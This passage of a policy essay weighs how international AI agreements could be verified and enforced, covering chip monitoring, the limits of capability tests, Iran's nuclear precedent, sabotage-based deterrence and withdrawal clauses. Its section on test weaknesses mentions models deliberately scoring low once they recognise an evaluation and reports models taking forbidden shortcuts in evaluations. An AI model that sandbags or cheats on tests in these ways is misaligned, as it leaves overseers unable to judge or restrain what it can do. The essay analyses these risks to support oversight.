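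A freeze on chip production makes violations easier to notice, because any AI chip in transit then needs an explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once inspectors track all new chips, they only have to search for hidden ones that existed when the agreement began. They can keep searching for this limited stock for years while it wears out.

Plan A replies that a larger lawful stock of chips makes any secret project relatively weaker. In one branch of its scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while lawful AI research uses some 100 million. The secret project would advance very slowly by comparison, and Plan A says other states would very likely detect it. This addresses the worry that a cheater might get ahead of everyone else, but does little about the worry that a secret project might build something dangerous, since 500,000 chips can train the same model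 however many others exist. Which worry matters more depends on whether the lawful projects' stronger AI systems could protect everyone from the cheater's.

### What a capability test can miss

Even a complete inventory of chips would not reveal what the models trained on them can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. A capability-triggered halt has to rely on tests, which can detect a dangerous capability late for several reasons.

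Models improve between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own, defined as the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this task length was doubling every eight months. Three months later it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold in six months, the longest interval between Anthropic's risk reports.

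Testing each model at its release would not close the gap. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI saw a jump in capability after it received an updated build of a model it already had. The institute wrote that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases."

Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance, which researchers call weak elicitation. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and amount of computing it is given. The institute's doubling times apply to runs in which a model may process at most 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. A hostile government could allow more, and could train the model further on the tested task. A model may also refuse a task it is able to do, so the institute has tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A low score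 is therefore only a lower bound on what someone else could get the model to do.

Testers may also never see a country's best model. A company can use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, and a government that wanted to avoid a halt could submit an older one. To know that they have tested the best model, inspectors have to account for the computing done in the country's declared data centres and rule out hidden ones. A capability-triggered halt therefore needs much of the same chip monitoring as a compute ban, and it can miss whatever that monitoring misses as well as any dangerous capabilities the tests fail to detect.

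Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. If it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions, it might deliberately do badly, and the halt would not begin. Models have also already broken the rules of tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers a study in which five models took forbidden shortcuts in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of their runs. Such shortcuts would tend to raise a score. Governments in an agreement would have to decide whether these runs count, and one that wanted to keep developing could insist that its model had only cheated.

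### From no successes to nothing but successes

The AI Security Institute published results on 1 December 2026 that show how a model could overshoot a trigger. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (a technical fault stopped the twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

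If an agreement had used success on this network as its trigger, testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have given no warning. The next model tested was already far past the threshold, so the halt would have begun from that level of capability. A jump between models like this one could easily span both the early warning sign and the dangerous capability. The first model to show the warning sign would then already have the dangerous capability, and the halt would provide no breakout time.

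A jump like this does not require a sudden leap in the underlying ability. To break into a network, a model has to get a long series of steps right. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, the whole attack succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For an attack of 32 steps, the length of one of the institute's earlier tests, that gives the following:

| Reliability per step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
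|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

Real models can retry a failed step, so the numbers are only illustrative. But scores on a test graded only as pass or fail at the end can stay near zero through years of progress and then rise steeply.

Tests graded by difficulty give more warning. The security company Irregular ran such tests on the same two generations, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a large but less abrupt improvement. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category. Governments choosing a trigger would do better to use a score of this kind and set the threshold at occasional success.

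Building a good test takes time as well. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy and that the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would have doubled in that period. GPT-6 Astra had also been in use since at least October, so the public learned of this result only weeks or months after the model appeared.

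Governments could also dispute what the result means. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three caveats: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. These caveats don't explain away the jump between generations, but a government that stood to lose from a halt could cite each of them in good faith and ask for a new test. If that test took as long to build as the first, the dispute would add five months.

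### Six layers of checks, mostly unbuilt

Baker and colleagues propose six overlapping detection methods because no single method covers both hidden chips and hidden uses of declared chips. Each method should be able to produce useful evidence even if the others fail. The researchers drew on 18 expert interviews and considered projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
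|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis. | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic with the declared work. | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware. |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work explains all the computing, and repeat parts of it on trusted chips. | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted clusters |
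| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations. | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are. |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. | Staff may lie successfully. |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals. | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence. |

The first three layers are still mostly proposals. Many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined attempt to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until research advances substantially. Estimates of how long development would take vary widely. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology in Plan A would need one to two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' views on checks built into hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total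 impossibility".

The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as feasible within a year. Nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff carefully. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a project in a given year, and their failures were independent, together they would have a 66 percent chance of exposing it that year. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once, and the combined chance would then be not much above 30 percent.

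These human sources are likely to work better under a compute ban than under a halt triggered by dangerous capabilities. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and guards, any of whom might talk, whereas only a few people in a company or ministry may know that a model has passed a forbidden threshold. The advantage is smaller for small sites, since a cluster of a few hundred chips needs hardly any staff.

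## What states can do in the time that remains

Detecting a violation helps only if other states respond to it. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued this in "After Detection: What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé pointed out that a government may cheat even when it expects to be caught, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

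Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four consequences a violator might fear. World opinion could turn against it. The injured country could respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts that Iklé expected little from most of these. World opinion is weak partly because people soon forget. Sanctions deter cautious governments more than reckless ones, and the injured country may drop them to protect policies it cares about more. Restoring the earlier military situation deters little, because the violator gains if nobody responds and otherwise ends up about where it would have been anyway. Iklé therefore wanted governments to show in advance that they would go beyond restoration, even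 if that meant higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

Roberts adds two problems that became clearer over the next forty years. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only some of them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Many governments also distrusted American evidence, and Roberts notes that they found it more convenient to dispute it than to help punish violators. An AI that might escape human control would threaten every country, which should help with the first problem, but only among governments that believe in the danger.

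### What Iran's year of warning bought

The 2015 nuclear deal was designed to give other governments a year to respond if Iran rushed for a bomb, but Iran never did. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in mid-2019, announced most of its steps, and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. By March 2022 its breakout time had fallen to as little as a week.

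Other governments knew about nearly all of this as it happened. Each step was too small to justify a war, and the United States had already imposed its strongest economic penalties before Iran broke any limit. The long breakout time had protected these governments against a sudden rush, but Iran shortened it gradually.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, inspectors had regular access to the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants before the strikes and reported no diversion of uranium there. When the Israeli prime minister announced the attack, he said Iran could produce a weapon within months or a year, but cited no evidence that it had decided to build one. A short breakout time can therefore provoke an attack even if nobody has detected a breakout.

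Analysts disagreed about what the strikes achieved. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* quotes a leaked American assessment that the strikes had set Iran back by "maybe a few months", which President Trump rejected. Fortune (2025) reported that the same assessment found that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium before the strikes and that its centrifuges were largely intact. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* cautions that the assessment was early and low-confidence.

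Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb, and that afterwards they thought it needed nine months to a year. The earlier estimates of a year or a week covered only the uranium, so they are not comparable with these. A second war, which began in February 2026, did not change the agencies' estimate, partly because the attacks concentrated on conventional military targets.

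The strikes therefore gained about six months, but the IAEA can no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

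A longer breakout time leaves other states less time to respond if detection is delayed by even more. If Iran needed four and a half months before the strikes, and inspectors would have noticed within one month, other states had at least three and a half months to respond. If Iran now needs ten and a half months but could work unnoticed for more than seven, they have less time than before. Spies and satellites may detect the work sooner, and Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, stresses that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to advance towards a bomb.

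The dispute between the United States and Iran was still unsettled at the end of 2026. They had signed an interim deal in June with a 60-day ceasefire, but in August an Iranian source told Hafezi (2026) that, in Tehran's view, the ceasefire had no start date (*Iran, US not discussing ceasefire extension, senior Iranian official says*). In November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed diplomacy. That month Iran declared that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. Trump said a deal was still possible, but *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* (The Jerusalem Post) reported that he had named a deeply buried site as the next target.

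### How long each response takes

No government has yet had to respond to a broken AI agreement, so the evidence on timing comes from nuclear cases and modeling. For some responses, there is hardly any evidence.

| Response | Evidence on timing | What the violator keeps meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding inspections | Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for about 17 months. | Everything |
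| Sanctions | UN sanctions on Iran returned a month after three European governments triggered them. | Its chips, models and staff |
| Cutting off chip supplies | In Gan's model, this delays a 12-month breakout by five months and a three-month breakout by eight days. | The chips it already has |
| Resuming development | Gan's examples allow the leader one or two months to restart. | Everything |
| Sabotage | The time depends on how much access the attackers gained beforehand. | Probably copies of its models and code |
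| Destroying data centres | The June 2025 campaign against Iran lasted 12 days. | Hidden chips, copied weights and its methods |

Refusing an inspection may count as a violation, but declaring a violation does not stop the work. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that the only inspections that quarter had been at an undamaged power plant.

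The sanctions on Iran returned quickly because the 2015 deal had laid down the procedure, and no single member of the Security Council could veto their return. Their economic effects take longer, and more than a year later Iran still had not let the inspectors back. Sanctions do sometimes work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, told Roberts that they had helped persuade its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But if a dangerous model is only months away, sanctions are mainly useful as a threat before the violation.

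Cutting off chips works slowly because a violator can keep using the chips it already has. The five-month delay in the table comes from stopping the growth in compute that Gan assumes. A cutoff would delay a short breakout less, because the violator would have received few new chips in that time anyway.

Bombing takes little time once leaders decide on it, but Iran had been exceeding its nuclear limits for about six years when the first bombs fell. Members of an AI agreement would have to act much sooner, so they would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to each kind of violation and have the means ready.

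Engineers can stop an AI far faster than governments can reach a decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is useful if the company or its government wants to stop, but in an overt breakout, the government that controls the system is breaking the agreement. Halting a job also does not delete the model.

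Plan A would give foreign governments some of this speed, because a country's chips would stop unless its rival kept renewing permission. Work would therefore stop by default during a dispute over evidence. But any party could also stop another's data centres over an unrelated quarrel, and the secure switches the plan needs may still be years away.

### Racing again or stopping the violator

Under a capability-triggered halt, the easiest response to cheating is to end the halt. The other developers still have their chips, their staff and models close to the threshold, so they can start again almost at once. Iklé called this restoration and described its weakness. A cheater gets ahead if it goes undetected, and if it is caught, it is back in the race it would have faced without an agreement.

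A restart also frees everyone else to resume work. If six companies in two countries had stopped just short of a dangerous model, one violation could set all six working on it. That might restore the balance of power if the main fear was that one country would dominate the others, but it would multiply the danger if the fear was that nobody could control the model. In Gan's model, the governments that most fear a race are also the least likely to restart one.

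Under a strict compute ban, fewer states could race a violator, and racing would defeat the ban's purpose. The number would depend on whether the ban removed chips or only monitored them. MIRI's draft leaves large stocks in declared data centres, so several governments could resume training, although they would start from weaker models and their teams would be out of practice. If governments had dismantled the chips, a rival without a hidden stock might need years to resume training. In both cases, the other states would have to stop the violator.

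Scher and colleagues write that no state inside or outside the agreement can be allowed to create superintelligence, and the draft's article on withdrawal leaves the provisions for protective action in force. Enforcers might therefore have to act against a nuclear power.

A ban gives states more time to respond to a violator if it starts early enough. In Gan's model, a violator needs 18 months to cover the whole capability scale, but only 2.9 months if it starts from the halfway point. A response that takes six months would be finished a year before the violator reaches the top of the scale in the first case, and about three months too late in the second.

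However, governments may find it hard to use the extra time. The first violation of a ban could be a hidden cluster of 50 chips or an oversized training run that produces a harmless model. Either would be a poor reason to threaten war, just as Iran's first few kilograms of enriched uranium over the limit were. Once a model is obviously dangerous, the case for drastic action is strong, but there may be no time left to act. Graduated penalties would help, because governments can impose a modest penalty without much debate. For example, a country that hid 50 chips might have to give up 5,000 declared ones, and lose more if it refused.

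### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without first negotiating a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

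The argument is that a state trying to build a superintelligence alone could either lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Rivals have reason to wreck the project in either case, so the state should expect this and not begin.

The rival would start with espionage and escalate only if milder measures failed. It could bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the model or its training data, or hack the developer so that training quietly goes wrong. It would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. States cannot currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and would still not protect them against hackers or disloyal staff.

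Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff stable:

- Each side should make clear in advance how it would escalate.
- Governments should build large data centres far from cities.
- They should agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.
- Inspectors, perhaps assisted by AI, should help distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial services.

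Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, including one that begins when a test finds a hazardous capability. Armed forces want some of those capabilities, such as hacking, and without verification each side would fear the other's secret work. This is a serious objection to a capability-triggered halt, since governments would have to stop just when a model becomes useful to their armed forces. The objection is weaker against an agreement with inspections and penalties.

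Hendrycks and colleagues' own proposal also depends on noticing a project in time. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the AI inside has begun to improve itself. The authors expect spies to find out, and say that for most companies a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. A secret government project would presumably have better security.

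There may also be too little time to escalate step by step. With the chips Plan A projects for 2033, an intelligence explosion might take only two weeks. A rival could hardly try espionage, wait to see whether covert sabotage had worked, and then turn to open attacks. It would have to strike hard at the first sign, when it was least sure what was happening. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works better when there are fewer chips, so a compute ban's limits would strengthen it.

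Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks that leave few traces, because training often goes wrong anyway and the victim may not suspect an attack. But a state that blames a software fault has no reason to be deterred, so the attacker has to choose between hiding the attack and showing that it is willing to attack again.

Sabotage may also only delay a program. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but Iran later installed more. The far heavier attack of 2025 set Iran back about six months. An AI developer that had copied its weights and code to another site, and still had enough chips, could recover faster than a country that has to rebuild an enrichment plant.

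The greatest danger is escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed it, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres would hit a nuclear power. A rival might also call any large lead a bid for domination. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce such misunderstandings through clear thresholds and inspections, but states would have to negotiate these, which make up much of an AI agreement. A compute limit would also give states a more definite threshold than one government's belief that another's project is too risky.

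### Leaving lawfully

A state can also break out without violating anything, by withdrawing first. Most arms agreements allow this after a period of notice.

| Agreement | Notice a member must give |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| ABM Treaty, first START treaty | 6 months |
| MIRI's draft for AI, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Paris Agreement | 12 months |
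| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

Notice removes the detection delay, because the state announces its plans. If it also keeps to the limits until the notice runs out, the others have the notice period *N* plus the breakout time *B* in which to respond. They are safe if

*N* + *B* > *R*.

If the response delay is six months and the breakout time from the halfway point is Gan's 2.9 months, four months' notice is just enough. If chips accumulate for two years, the breakout time falls to 24 days, and the same notice leaves the other states more than a month short. An agreement that lets chips accumulate would therefore need longer notice over time.

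*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for a different purpose, as the notice period for leaving an agreement. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute limit, and imagines that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match them and starts building a data centre. Finke wants members to be able to leave before that country catches up, and bases the notice period on the fastest such project so far, which took around four months.

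A short notice period helps a member that has to leave quickly, but also one that wants to break out. If a member can lawfully build during the notice period, it could have a new data centre ready on the day it leaves. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by making a departing state give up the means to build dangerous AI before it leaves. According to the draft's commentary, this requirement goes beyond what was readily found in earlier treaties.

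North Korea shows how little a notice period may be worth. In 1993 it gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many states still do not accept the withdrawal as valid. Other governments had nearly four years between that announcement and North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and they did not prevent the test.

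Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up. But a member might still claim a right to withdraw, because the law of treaties makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could well qualify as such a change.

States are less likely to leave or cheat if they can see how the restrictions might end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. Finke compares several possible tests for relaxing an AI agreement, such as expert consensus, progress in safety research or a period without AI accidents. Each has weaknesses. For example, a party that wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause an accident, and companies that wanted them lifted would try to meet the wording of a test without making AI safe.

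Since nobody can yet write a good test, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose one. If the parties could not agree on a test within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal would use the final months to prepare. In effect, every member could plan a lawful breakout for the day the agreement ended, and the stock of chips then would determine how fast the race began.

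### A collapsed deal and a hidden project

Besides the 50 percent chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years, there is the risk from hidden projects. One Plan A author puts the chance that such a project overtakes the lawful developers, or comes close enough to force them to act, at about 20 percent. Spread evenly over the decade, these risks are about 7 and 2 percent a year.

Both are personal judgements, and past agreements are only a rough check on the first. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the Washington Naval Treaty about fourteen, while the United States left the Iran deal after less than three. An AI agreement would restrict something far more commercially valuable than any of these did.

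The two risks have opposite implications for stockpiled chips. If the deal collapses, every government can use its whole stock at once, and inspections can't help because the chips are used openly. In Gan's model, two years of growth in compute cut the time needed for a decisive lead between equal rivals from 12 months to 3.9 months. The risk of collapse is therefore a reason to keep the stock small or to make sure that states can destroy it. Plan A does the latter by placing data centres where a rival could destroy them.

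The risk that a hidden project will overtake lawful developers is a reason to let those developers have more chips, as long as the extra chips do not leak to the project.

The author who compared the two risks considers a hidden project's success about 1.3 times as bad as a collapse, so collapse still accounts for almost twice as much expected harm. On these numbers, a larger chip stock that halved the risk from hidden projects, from 20 to 10 percent, would be worth having only if it made a collapse less than about 26 percent worse. The calculation leaves out the safer but less efficient methods that more chips would allow. If governments failed to destroy the chips when the deal collapsed, the benefits of those methods would have to make up for any harm beyond that limit.
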